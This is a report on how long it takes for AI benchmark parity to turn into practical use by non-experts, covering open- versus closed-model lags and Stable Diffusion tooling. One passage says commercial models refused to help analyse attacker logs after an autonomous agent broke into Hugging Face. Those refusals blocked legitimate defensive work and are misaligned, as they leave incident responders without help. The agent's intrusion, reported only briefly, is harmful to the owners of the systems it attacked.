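# The time lag between AI benchmark parity and practical use by non-experts

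## What benchmark parity and practical usability mean

An AI model can match a leading system, or a human expert, on a test long before an ordinary person can get the same result from it. The usability lag is the time between those two dates. There are plenty of published figures on model scores and release dates, but few on when someone without training could first get the same result, so most estimates of the lag use dates that cover only part of it. The length of the lag matters to anyone who has to prepare for the technology, such as a hospital whose patients will arrive with a chatbot's diagnosis, or a government that wants defences ready before a dangerous skill becomes common. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability the adaptation buffer.

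A non-expert here is someone without training in the task. They may still be a good programmer, which greatly affects how soon a new model becomes useful to them.

### Models, scores and the software around them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. A model is a computer program that turns an input into an output using its parameters, or weights, which are billions or sometimes trillions of numbers adjusted during training. Customers can use a closed model only through its developer's own service, because the developer keeps the weights private. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

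"Open-weight" is a weaker standard than "open source". Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Someone who only wants to run the model doesn't need that information.

Most people can do little with a model's weights alone. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, distinguish a model from a system, which combines one or more models with other components, such as a chat interface, so that people can use them. Tooling is the general name for this surrounding software, such as installers, interfaces and agent programs. A harness is tooling that gives a model tools, memory and a procedure so that it can carry out long tasks. Bengio and colleagues use the word scaffolding for much the same thing,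 and give the example of a calculator app, which may improve a system's mathematics.

Fine-tuning changes a finished model by training it further on a small set of examples, to adapt it to a purpose. Fine-tuning and better tooling can both improve what a user gets without a new model release. They can also raise the benchmark score. Developers often test a model inside a harness they have tuned for it, so a user who downloads only the weights may not get the performance that the published score reflects.

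### Parity with the best model and parity with experts

Benchmark parity is the point at which a model scores as well as a named reference, such as the best closed model or a group of human experts. The start date of the lag depends on which reference is used.

When closed models are the reference, open-weight models are compared with the frontier, the best performance of any model at a given date. The release-date lag is the time between the release of a closed model with a given score and the release of the first open-weight model to match it. Recent estimates of this lag are a few months. Mozilla gives about four, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put one new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind.

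With experts as the reference, the lag begins when any model, open or closed, scores as well as people trained in the task. An open-weight model can match the frontier before it matches experts, or the reverse. Suppose trained people score 70 on a benchmark. A closed model scores 60 in January, and an open-weight model reaches 60 in May. The open-weight model has caught up with the January frontier, but both models are still worse than the experts. In June a new closed model scores 80. By October an open-weight model has reached 72, which beats the experts but trails the frontier by eight points.

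Researchers often haven't collected an expert baseline. When they have, it stays fixed while the frontier moves with each new release, though the baseline's level depends on which experts they recruited and how much time they allowed.

Neither kind of parity determines how much a person gets out of the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks (2026)* compared novices who could use several frontier models on computer-based biology tasks with a control group who could not. The assisted novices outscored the control group on seven of eight benchmarks, and outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. So for some digital tasks the usability lag may be close to zero. But the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices' answers didn't reflect everything the models could do.

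A benchmark may also not resemble the work people want AI to do. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured (2026)* uses the term "proxy displacement" for treating a convenient score as a valid measure of a complicated real-world ability without evidence that it is one. For example, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan observes in the slide deck *AI as Normal Technology* that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

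### A chain of dates

For a single capability, six dates lie between the first demonstration and a non-expert's success:

1. A developer shows the capability, usually in a closed model.
2. An open-weight model matches the score.
3. Its developer publishes the weights for download.
4. The model runs on hardware that the user has.
5. Somebody packages it in a tool that the user can install and operate.
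6. A non-expert uses the tool and gets the result.

Published estimates of the lag between open and closed models measure the time until an open model matches a closed model's benchmark scores or is available to download. For people who have to run the model themselves, most of the wait may come after that.

Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, illustrates the difference between benchmark parity and practical usability. *Moonshot AI releases weights for Kimi-K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the model performed almost level with the frontier and was two to three times easier to run. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, opened a hosted service the same day so that people could use the model on Moonshot's computers, and released the weights on 27 July. Moonshot recommends running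 the model on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models. Kimi K3 is easier to run only in comparison with other giant models, so the release of its weights changed little for a household or a small firm.

Other releases have had quite different timings. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it. Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss all came with weights on the day they were announced, and the smaller version of gpt-oss needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek also released six distillations of R1, which are smaller models trained to imitate its outputs. These shorten the wait for hardware, but the large model's score doesn't apply to them, so somebody has to test each one before calling it a match. Commey picked these five releases to show different paths, and they don't show how long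 the delay typically is.

The dates can also overlap or occur in reverse order. A tool written for last year's models may accept this year's weights within hours, so the packaging predates the model. Hosted services are the larger exception, because a closed model with a good chat window can give non-experts a capability on the first day, months before any open-weight model matches it. Kimi K3 was available as a hosted service eleven days before its weights were.

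Downloadable models matter even when a website offers the same capability, because a provider can monitor a hosted model, withdraw it, or build it to refuse certain requests. Commey describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, responded in July 2026 after an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. The response team wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. The commercial models it tried first refused, apparently because the evidence contained real attack commands, so the team finished the job on its own machines with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. The team was skilled and had paid access to frontier models, but for this task the date that mattered was when it could run a capable model itself, rather than the hosted date.

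### Having a model and being able to use it

Commey separates possession of a model from effective use of it. Let *T* be the first moment at which some actor can use an adequate substitute for a model that its developer has withheld. "Adequate" refers to a specified capability over a specified period. A model might serve well for finding software vulnerabilities and be no substitute at all when the job is to break into a network unaided or to deploy a patch. If the developer does publish the weights, a second quantity comes in: ℓ, the delay between publication and the actor's effective use of what was published. Counting both from the day of publication, the actor has the capability from

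min(*T*, ℓ),

whichever comes sooner. A small clinic could download a model on the first day and still get its first useful result from a rival company's product, because that product arrived before the clinic had managed to set up the download.

Several obstacles may delay effective use after the download, and Commey gives the rule for combining them. The total delay is the time the slowest obstacle takes if people can work on them all at once, or the sum of the times if each has to wait for the one before. So halving the time for a single step, say by making the model smaller, sometimes doesn't shorten the user's wait.

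Commey gives a definition but no measurement. The paper sets ℓ to zero in its baseline calculation and lists the time from access to working protection among the quantities that nobody has yet measured. It also treats access as all or nothing, whereas real users succeed on some attempts and fail on others. A usability lag therefore has a value only once someone specifies the group of users, the task and the success rate they must reach.

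The description of the group should include its skill. Better tooling does not always reduce the skill needed, because a harness that removes the need for one skill may require another. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents (2025)* studied ordinary people using commercial AI agents, which carry out a series of steps in real software, for the kinds of tasks their makers advertise. It found that barriers persisted even in these finished products. With an agent, the user's job changes from writing a good request to delegating, watching and stepping in, and a mistake in an early step can spoil later ones or do something irreversible.

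A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of user matters. On 1 March an open-weight model matches trained archivists at transcribing eighteenth-century handwriting, and its developer publishes the weights that day. Three people with no training in old handwriting want to read old family letters, and each will be satisfied when nine pages in ten come out readable.

- A software engineer with a powerful workstation gets the model running over a weekend. Her lag is three days.
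- A volunteer at a local history society has an ordinary laptop and can install programs but not write them. He needs a compressed version of the model, which appears on 10 April, and a desktop program that supports it, which appears on 30 April. The later date governs. He then spends two weeks learning how to photograph the pages properly, and his lag comes to 74 days.
- A retired teacher has only a phone. A company launches a suitable app on 6 November, it works at the first attempt, and her lag is 250 days.

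The date of practical use can change while the benchmark score stays the same. If the developer also opened a free website on 1 March, the teacher could read her letters that afternoon, before the engineer. If the requirement were raised to 99 pages in 100, perhaps none of the three would have reached practical use yet.

### Usability and adoption

Usability is whether people can use AI for a task, and adoption is whether they do. People can go years without using a tool they are able to use. Most statistics about AI in daily life measure adoption.

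*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), the Knight First Amendment Institute essay behind Narayanan's slides, divides the spread of a technology into stages that run at different speeds. Invention is the development of new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns them into products, and adoption is the decision to use one. Diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads. A review of their work in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, gives an example in which a developer creates the next version of a language model (invention), somebody builds a better legal research tool on it (innovation), and law firms start using the tool in large numbers (diffusion).

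Usability comes after a product exists and before people decide to adopt it. It begins when the product works well enough that a given group could succeed with it, whether or not anyone in the group has bought it. Narayanan's slides match each stage to a kind of evidence: benchmarks for methods, uplift studies for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the slower adaptation of organisations. Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with ordinary resources such as a web search. Uplift studies come closest to measuring usability because experimenters give people the tool and observe whether they can do the task, regardless of whether they would have sought it out.

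Adoption figures depend heavily on whether one counts users or hours of use. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. Narayanan's slides cite 40% of American adults using generative AI, with a question mark after the figure, alongside an estimate that the technology was used in only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week counts as a user but barely affects the share of work hours.

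Low adoption is weak evidence that something was hard to use. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) assert in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, despite the excitement over its release in January 2025. That is a sweeping claim from an industry newsletter. Even if it is roughly right, people may have been able to use R1 but preferred something else.

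The boundary between usability and adoption is sometimes blurry. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later piece by Narayanan and Kapoor, notes that hardly anyone was using "thinking" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, nearly a year after the first ones came out. Use rose sharply once OpenAI's GPT-5 began choosing between models automatically. On one reading, the better models had been usable all along and people had not adopted them. But people can hardly use a setting they do not know exists, and on that reading the automatic switch was tooling that ended a usability lag. Which reading applies depends on whether the named group includes people who have not been told about the setting.

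Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects of AI to take decades. Most recently, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that human and organisational change will limit the pace more than capabilities will. Their argument concerns adoption across a whole society, so it is compatible with very short usability lags. Productivity depends on this slower process, because a firm gains little from a tool that three employees can use and the other three hundred ignore. Misuse can happen sooner, because a fraud or a break-in may need only one person who can get the model to work, and that person does not have to wait for an organisation to change its habits.

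## How far open models trail closed ones on benchmarks

On most general measures, open-weight models reach the scores of the best closed models three to six months later. They take longer on tests with unpublished questions. These figures measure the time between release dates, so they exclude the time someone then needs to get the open model running.

These estimates also leave out the time a closed model spends inside the company before release. Cloutier and colleagues note, for example, that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before the public could use it.

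### Timing each threshold

The simplest way to measure the lag uses one benchmark and a series of threshold scores, usually five percentage points apart. For each threshold, an analyst finds the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it, and counts the months between their releases.

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and it crossed several benchmark thresholds. DeepSeek's R1 crossed several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, 130 days later, so the lag for each of these is 4.3 months.

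Calculating the lag is easy, but few benchmarks have results for every important model. The measured lag is too long if nobody tested the open model that would have crossed a threshold first, and too short if the missing model is closed. A 2026 analysis that applied this method to 17 benchmarks handled missing results case by case. The analysts excluded a crossing if an untested model would probably have crossed earlier and changed the lag much. They counted a pair of models only once per benchmark, even if it accounted for several thresholds. That left about 110 measurements. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial judgements, and the analysts overruled some of them, always to include a measurement.

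The first model to cross a benchmark threshold often does so partly by luck, scoring a little above its true level. Benchmarks tend to include more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances at a lucky score, which may make the lag look longer than it is.

A lag can also be dated by when it starts or when it ends, so the 4.3 months could describe September 2024 or January 2025. If it is dated to September, the lag is the time open models needed to match the best closed model of that date, which is usually what a planner wants to know. But nobody can measure this for the newest closed models, because open models haven't matched them yet, and an average that leaves out these unfinished gaps will be too low.

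Suppose closed models cross five thresholds on 1 January, and open models cross them 3, 4, 5, 9 and 12 months later. The true average lag is 6.6 months. An analyst who calculates the average on 1 July sees only the three gaps that have closed, and gets 4 months. If analysts repeated this mistake every year, the lag would always seem to have shrunk recently.

If the same 4.3-month gap is dated to January 2025, when the open model caught up, it measures how old the gaps are that a new open model closes. The 17-benchmark analysis dates gaps this way because its averages then include only gaps that have already closed, which makes the 2026 figure comparable with the 2024 one. The averages also include some old gaps, because a strong new model may cross low thresholds that closed models passed long before. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, has a gap of about ten months on one benchmark, although the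 model as a whole was less far behind than that.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can only distinguish between models for a while, because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the index, says in its *Methodology* that the approach comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams.

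The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and *α* is the benchmark's slope. When *C* equals *D*, the exponent is zero, so the expected score is 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on it. WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the same improvement takes about 35 points.

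A computer program then looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. This works even when two models have no benchmark in common, because other models have taken both sets of tests and their results show which set is harder. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths were missing.

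The ECI's units are arbitrary, with the scale fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index with work by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. When the index launched, five ECI points corresponded to about a doubling in task length.

Ho and colleagues admit that no single number can fully describe a model's capabilities. In their data, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models did the opposite. An open model can therefore have the same ECI as a closed one and still be noticeably worse at a particular user's task.

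In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average difference in score was 7 points. The lag varied a lot. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4. Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model for a few weeks in the summer of 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

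Epoch repeated the exercise in May 2026, using the first five months of that year, and found an average lag of four months and 8 points. This isn't good evidence that the lag had grown, because four months is well inside the earlier confidence interval and Epoch had switched from averaging across levels of capability to averaging across days.

The four-month figure also depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch recalculated the index many times with resampled scores, and counted an open model as level with an earlier closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the runs. A model that is probably somewhat worse can pass that test. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The 8-point gap suggests a similar lag, since Epoch calculates that the frontier has risen by about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024,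 and 8 points take nearly seven months at that rate. For someone who needs an open model to be really as good as the closed one, six months is the better estimate for early 2026.

Mozilla reports that the difference had narrowed to five points by 1 September, when the best open model, Kimi K3, had 157.3 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 162.5. Mozilla also fitted trends to METR's task lengths and found a lag of about 4.4 months. Closed models' task length grows by a factor of 1.74 in that time, so when an open model could manage a seven-hour task, a closed one would manage a twelve-hour task.

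The most recent figures come from Raschka, who used an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December, although neither it nor its closed equivalent had changed. The lag grows by one day every day until a better open model arrives, so a figure taken on a release date will usually be lower than the average over a year. Raschka also found that the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was much further behind, at 177 days.

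### Different indices, different lags

Raschka measures the lag from the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high as an open model to the day the open model's weights became public. The table uses this rule for four open models. Its Artificial Analysis figures come from Raschka, except the one for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) provides that figure, using a related index from Artificial Analysis. The ECI column uses scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026. For Kimi K3, the lag is 144 days, from the release of GPT-5.4 Pro, the first closed model with a higher ECI, to 27 July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights. Counting to Kimi K3's announcement on 16 July instead would give 133 days.

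| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind on Artificial Analysis | Days behind on the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 | 33 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 130 | 34 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | about 103 | 210 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 | 144 |

R1 has the longest lag of the four models on Artificial Analysis and almost the shortest on the ECI. This is partly because the two organisations use different benchmarks, and partly because each lag is measured from the release date of a closed model, so a tiny change in a score can change the lag by weeks. For example, Llama 3.1 405B has an ECI of 128.97, a level Claude 3.5 Sonnet had passed 33 days earlier. GPT-4o, released 71 days before Llama, scored 128.80. If Llama had scored a fifth of a point lower, its lag would have more than doubled, from 33 days to 71. The 0.17-point gap between the two models is far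 smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

The measured lag depends on the rule for counting it as well as on the index. When R1 was released, it scored higher on the ECI than o1-preview, which was 130 days old, but lower than the full version of o1, which was 34 days old. Counting from o1-preview gives a lag of 4.3 months, while Raschka's rule gives only about one month. Cloutier and colleagues combined benchmarks typical of that period into one score, on which R1 was still 12.1 points short of o1. By their measure, open models caught up only when DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview.

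Analysts also disagree about the trend. Cloutier and colleagues think that open models are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that the time open models take to match an era's first leading closed model halves from one era to the next. In the most recent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. Three eras are few for a trend, though, and the result depends on which model starts each era. For example, Gemini 3 Pro came out six days before Opus 4.5 and has a higher ECI, which Kimi K2.6 did not reach.

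Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, shows that a single index can give a misleading picture of the lag between open and closed models. On the main Artificial Analysis index, the lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin didn't take this prediction very seriously, and repeated the calculation with 18 separate benchmarks. The average lag across them stayed almost flat, at just under five months, for the whole period. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

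The 17-benchmark analysis found that the lag was smallest around the release of R1 and had grown since. Together, these results don't establish whether the lag is growing or shrinking. A planner would do better to assume a lag of three to six months that varies with each release than to rely on any of the trend lines.

### Public and private tests

The lag depends much more clearly on whether the benchmark is public. The 17-benchmark analysis covered nine public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and eight private ones, whose owners withhold the questions. In 2026, open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on the private ones.

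WeirdML, one of the private benchmarks, is an extreme case. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a 2025 post about its results, reported that R1 had not really matched OpenAI's first reasoning models on these unusual tasks, and neither had the updated R1 or the Chinese models that followed it. Open models still had not caught up eleven months after o1-preview.

One likely explanation is that open-model developers train harder for the public tests. Cloutier and colleagues point out that a developer can do this without cheating, by building practice tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark and training the model on them. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, suspects that the leading Chinese developers focus on benchmarks slightly more than the leading American ones, because they want to be seen as close behind. American companies pay very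 high prices for new practice environments, and the developers following them can buy the same material later at a steep discount. But Lambert considers the Chinese models strong, and rejects the idea that training for benchmarks alone explains their position.

A related problem is contamination, in which test questions get into the training data and a model can remember an answer instead of working it out. Closed models can have this problem too, so it would explain the difference only if open-model developers filtered their data less carefully. That is possible, but benchmark scores alone aren't enough to distinguish it from heavy practice on similar questions. Some known leaks also favour closed models. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and the ARC-AGI puzzles have passed through closed developers' services during testing. If either leak raised closed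 models' scores, the estimate of 8 to 10 months overstates the lag.

Faulty hosting could also exaggerate the private lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and run the open model through another company that promises not to store the data. Epoch's records, for example, list results for Kimi K2.5 hosted by Fireworks and GLM-4.7 hosted by Together. A small error in the host's setup can lower a model's scores without anyone noticing. Testers can look for such errors by comparing several hosts, but ruling them out completely is hard. A customer who rents an open model from a badly configured host would get the same weakened version, so this problem is part of the usability lag even if it makes the benchmark comparison unfair.

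The private tests may also cover harder or more unusual subjects. When the analysts grouped the benchmarks by type, the reasoning tests had the largest lag, but all three were private, so the data can't show whether the subject or the secrecy caused it. Only three of the nine public benchmarks had scores from one independent tester who treated all models alike. Many of the other public scores came from the models' developers, who could choose the settings.

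Training towards the test is probably the biggest reason open models do worse on private benchmarks. It fits the developers' incentives, and Epoch AI considers it a plausible explanation, adding that its own four-month estimate may therefore be too low. The leaks and hosting problems mostly affect results on private benchmarks, so 8 to 10 months is probably somewhat too high. A reasonable guess for the lag on an unfamiliar task is six to nine months.

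A test of furniture assembly gives a figure in that range. Epoch researchers showed models 60 photographs from three builds of IKEA furniture to test their visual and spatial reasoning. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Seven months is a big difference at that pace. If the improvement was steady, the best closed score would have been about 44% seven months before it reached 80%. Few developers are likely to have trained for this test specifically, but open models may just be weaker at understanding images, and three pieces of furniture are a small sample. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates a similar lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks.

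### Equal scores and unequal use

Even a correct score can make two models look more alike than they are in practice. A benchmark usually reports an average, but a single mistake in a long job may ruin the whole result. If a job has 20 steps and all of them have to go right, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the job on about 82% of attempts, while a model that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish on about 54%. A benchmark that tests single steps would show a difference of two points between these models.

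Lambert sees this lack of robustness in open models. They handle very long inputs less well, and users have to clear an agent's working memory and start again more often than with Claude or OpenAI's Codex. Lambert also expects open models to struggle in fields such as accounting, law and healthcare, where the training data are more often private and the work depends on specialised software. There is very little evidence about these fields so far because good tests are hard to design.

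Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 may beat it on their combined score. They say that Anthropic has built better products around its model, and that public benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work. A better open model would not remove the difference in products.

Closed models can also be less useful than their benchmark scores suggest. Gemini 3 had excellent benchmark results, but Lambert found it nearly irrelevant among the agents people were using. GPT-5.2 outscored Claude Opus 4.5 on the benchmarks Cloutier and colleagues chose, but was no better to use. So when users prefer a closed model to an open one with the same score, the open model's training is not necessarily the reason.

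Lambert names WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of abstract puzzles, as tests where open models are very far behind. But he says that open models do unexpectedly well on countless other, unimportant benchmarks. Training towards the test does not easily explain this, since a developer has little reason to prepare for an obscure benchmark that few customers will look at. Lambert concludes that open models are less robust than closed ones but not fundamentally different from them, and much closer than many people expected.

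Customers are also paying to use open models. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks alone now processes more than 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, twice the volume OpenAI's service for programmers handled at the end of March 2026. This measures adoption mostly by people with technical skill, but they are unlikely to run so much work through models that are only good at tests.

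For many users, whether a model is good enough for a particular job matters more than how far it lags behind the frontier. One programmer with access to both Claude Opus 4.6 and a much smaller open Qwen model sometimes chooses Qwen because it needs close supervision, which keeps the programmer familiar with the code. Smaller models like this are the ones most people could run at home. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

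## Image generators after the release of Stable Diffusion

In less than a year, image generators went from a closed demonstration to a program that an untrained person could install at home. Announcements and code repositories record most of the steps, many with exact dates.

A text-to-image model turns a written description into a picture. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, a closed model, on 6 April 2022. One of its first pictures was a vintage-style photograph of a corgi on a beach (Kahn, *Move over, Photoshop*, 2022). OpenAI first gave access to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022). It started admitting up to 1,000 people a week in May (OpenAI, *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, 2022) and began inviting a million people in July (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). Anyone could sign up from 28 September, 175 days after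 the announcement. *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (SiliconANGLE, 2022) attributes the slow opening to safety concerns, so the wait was OpenAI's choice and had little to do with how hard the model was to use.

Stable Diffusion was the open-weight alternative. Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work. At first, only researchers could get the weights, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. The public release followed on 22 August 2022 (Willison, 2022, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*), 138 days after OpenAI's announcement. The timeline below uses the public release as day 0.

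### How close Stable Diffusion came to DALL-E 2

Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 were about equal in realism. In *TeTIm-Eval*, Galatolo, Cimino and Cogotti (2022) showed 183 people a caption with two pictures, one real and one generated, and asked which was real. People identified the real picture 62% of the time when the other was from Stable Diffusion and 63% when it was from DALL-E 2, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The 5,010 answers covered five models, or roughly a thousand each, so a one-point difference could easily be due to chance.

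Both models also had a CLIP score of 29. The CLIP score is an automatic measure of how well a picture matches its caption. This is weaker evidence, because the developers of both models used CLIP, the program that computes the score, to build them. Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, also found that automatic measures generally agree only weakly with human judgements.

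DALL-E 2 was better than Stable Diffusion at following instructions. Petsiuk, Siemenn and colleagues (2022) collected 3,600 ratings from twenty computer science graduate students for *Human Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models on a Multi-Task Benchmark*. DALL-E 2 averaged 65.7% on drawing the right number of objects, against 54.4% for Stable Diffusion, and 81.7% against 70.2% on faces. The two models scored about the same on shapes, at 56.8% and 57.6%. When Lee and colleagues compared 26 models in 2023, DALL-E 2 again did well at matching the prompt, while Openjourney, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, stood out for the look of its pictures.

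Stable Diffusion, an open model, had reached parity with DALL-E 2 on realism by the day of its release, so it was a good substitute for someone who wanted a convincing landscape. It had not reached parity on complicated prompts, such as a request for twelve boats in three rows.

### From weights to a working program

Both models start with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture that fits the prompt is left. Stable Diffusion keeps its hardware requirement low by doing this on a compressed version of the picture, an eighth as wide and high, and then expanding the result. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* gave the requirement as 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good gaming computer of the time had, and recommended Nvidia cards.

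People without a suitable graphics card could use DreamStudio, Stability AI's website, from the first day, so those who only wanted a picture faced no usability lag after the release. People who wanted to run the model themselves, without a company's filters or charges, had to wait for volunteers to build the tools.

| Days since release | Date | What became available | What the user no longer needed |
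|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 August 2022 | Weights, DreamStudio, first code for a browser interface | On the website, anything but a prompt |
| 10 | 1 September 2022 | Written instructions for Macs | Working out the installation alone |
| by 13 | 4 September 2022 | Editing from an existing picture | Describing the whole layout in words |
| 15 | 6 September 2022 | First DreamBooth code for Stable Diffusion | A large training set |
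| by 18 | 9 September 2022 | "One click" script for the browser interface | Most typed commands |
| 20 | 11 September 2022 | Diffusion Bee, an app for Macs | Programming |
| by 39 | 30 September 2022 | Support for 4-gigabyte cards, aids for writing prompts | A large graphics card, some skill with prompts |
| 71–100 | November 2022 | Civitai, a site for sharing fine-tuned versions | Doing the fine-tuning |
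| by 152 | 21 January 2023 | Low-rank adaptation in the browser interface | A full copy of the model for each subject |
| 320 | 8 July 2023 | Low-rank training in a Windows program | Programming, for those who train their own |

The rows marked "by" come from *Stable Diffusion web UI* (2022), the description file of the most complete of these browser interfaces. Each line of the file is dated by its last edit, so a feature may be somewhat older than its date here. All the dates in the table show when a tool became available. They don't come from trials in which untrained people tried to produce a particular picture, so we can't tell from them how many would have succeeded.

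Programming was the first obstacle. A volunteer known as AUTOMATIC1111 opened the repository for a browser interface on the day Stable Diffusion was released, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The interface let people use the model by filling in boxes, but they still had to install it. Even the "one click" script of day 18 required them to install the programming tools Python and git first.

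Mac owners got the simplest way to run Stable Diffusion. On day 10, *Run Stable Diffusion on your M1 Mac's GPU* (Willison, 2022) linked to detailed written instructions. Ten days later, the engineer Divam Gupta announced Diffusion Bee, an app that he said needed no technical knowledge (quoted in DesignTAXI's *Free Mac App Lets You Generate AI Art Easily, In One Click*). Gruber (2022) wrote the next day that installation on recent Macs had been tricky, partly because of Python, but now only required copying an app into a folder.

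Somebody with a suitable Mac waited 158 days from OpenAI's announcement to a working program at home, including 138 days for comparable open weights and 20 for tooling. The lag between release dates would have been a good estimate of that wait. It would have been a worse estimate for the owner of an old Windows computer, who needed a program that used less memory and was simple to install. Ecosyste.ms dates the repository of one graphical Windows program to day 6, but a repository's creation date doesn't show when the program first worked for other people.

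The memory requirement fell quickly. By day 39 the browser interface ran on graphics cards with 4 gigabytes of memory, and some users reported success with 2. The interface had also begun to reduce the need to learn prompt writing. Users could list what they did not want in a picture, save phrases that worked as reusable styles, or have the program guess a prompt from an existing image. It stored the settings inside each picture file, so a beginner could load a picture they liked and start from its maker's prompt.

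Other tools made up for the model's weaknesses. By day 13, users could start from a photograph or repaint one part of a picture, and by day 57 they could sketch in colour inside the program. To get twelve boats in three rows, a user could draw blobs in that arrangement and have the model turn them into boats. This took more effort than typing the request into DALL-E 2, but it partly closed a gap that still appeared on the benchmark, which tested only prompts.

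### Fine-tuning and the sharing sites

A general model can draw a dog, but not a particular person's dog. Three days after Stable Diffusion's release, Google researchers published DreamBooth, a method for depicting a specific subject. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz et al.) fine-tunes a model to connect one subject with a unique identifier, which the user then puts in a prompt to show the subject in new scenes, poses or lighting. The researchers had developed the method on Google's Imagen, which outsiders couldn't use. A volunteer adapted it to Stable Diffusion in a repository that Ecosyste.ms dates to 15 days after the release.

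Hugging Face's *DreamBooth fine-tuning example* says that three to five pictures of the subject are enough to fine-tune a model. Users still needed some skill because, according to the same instructions, the method is very sensitive to its settings and easily overfits, which means the model copies the training pictures too closely.

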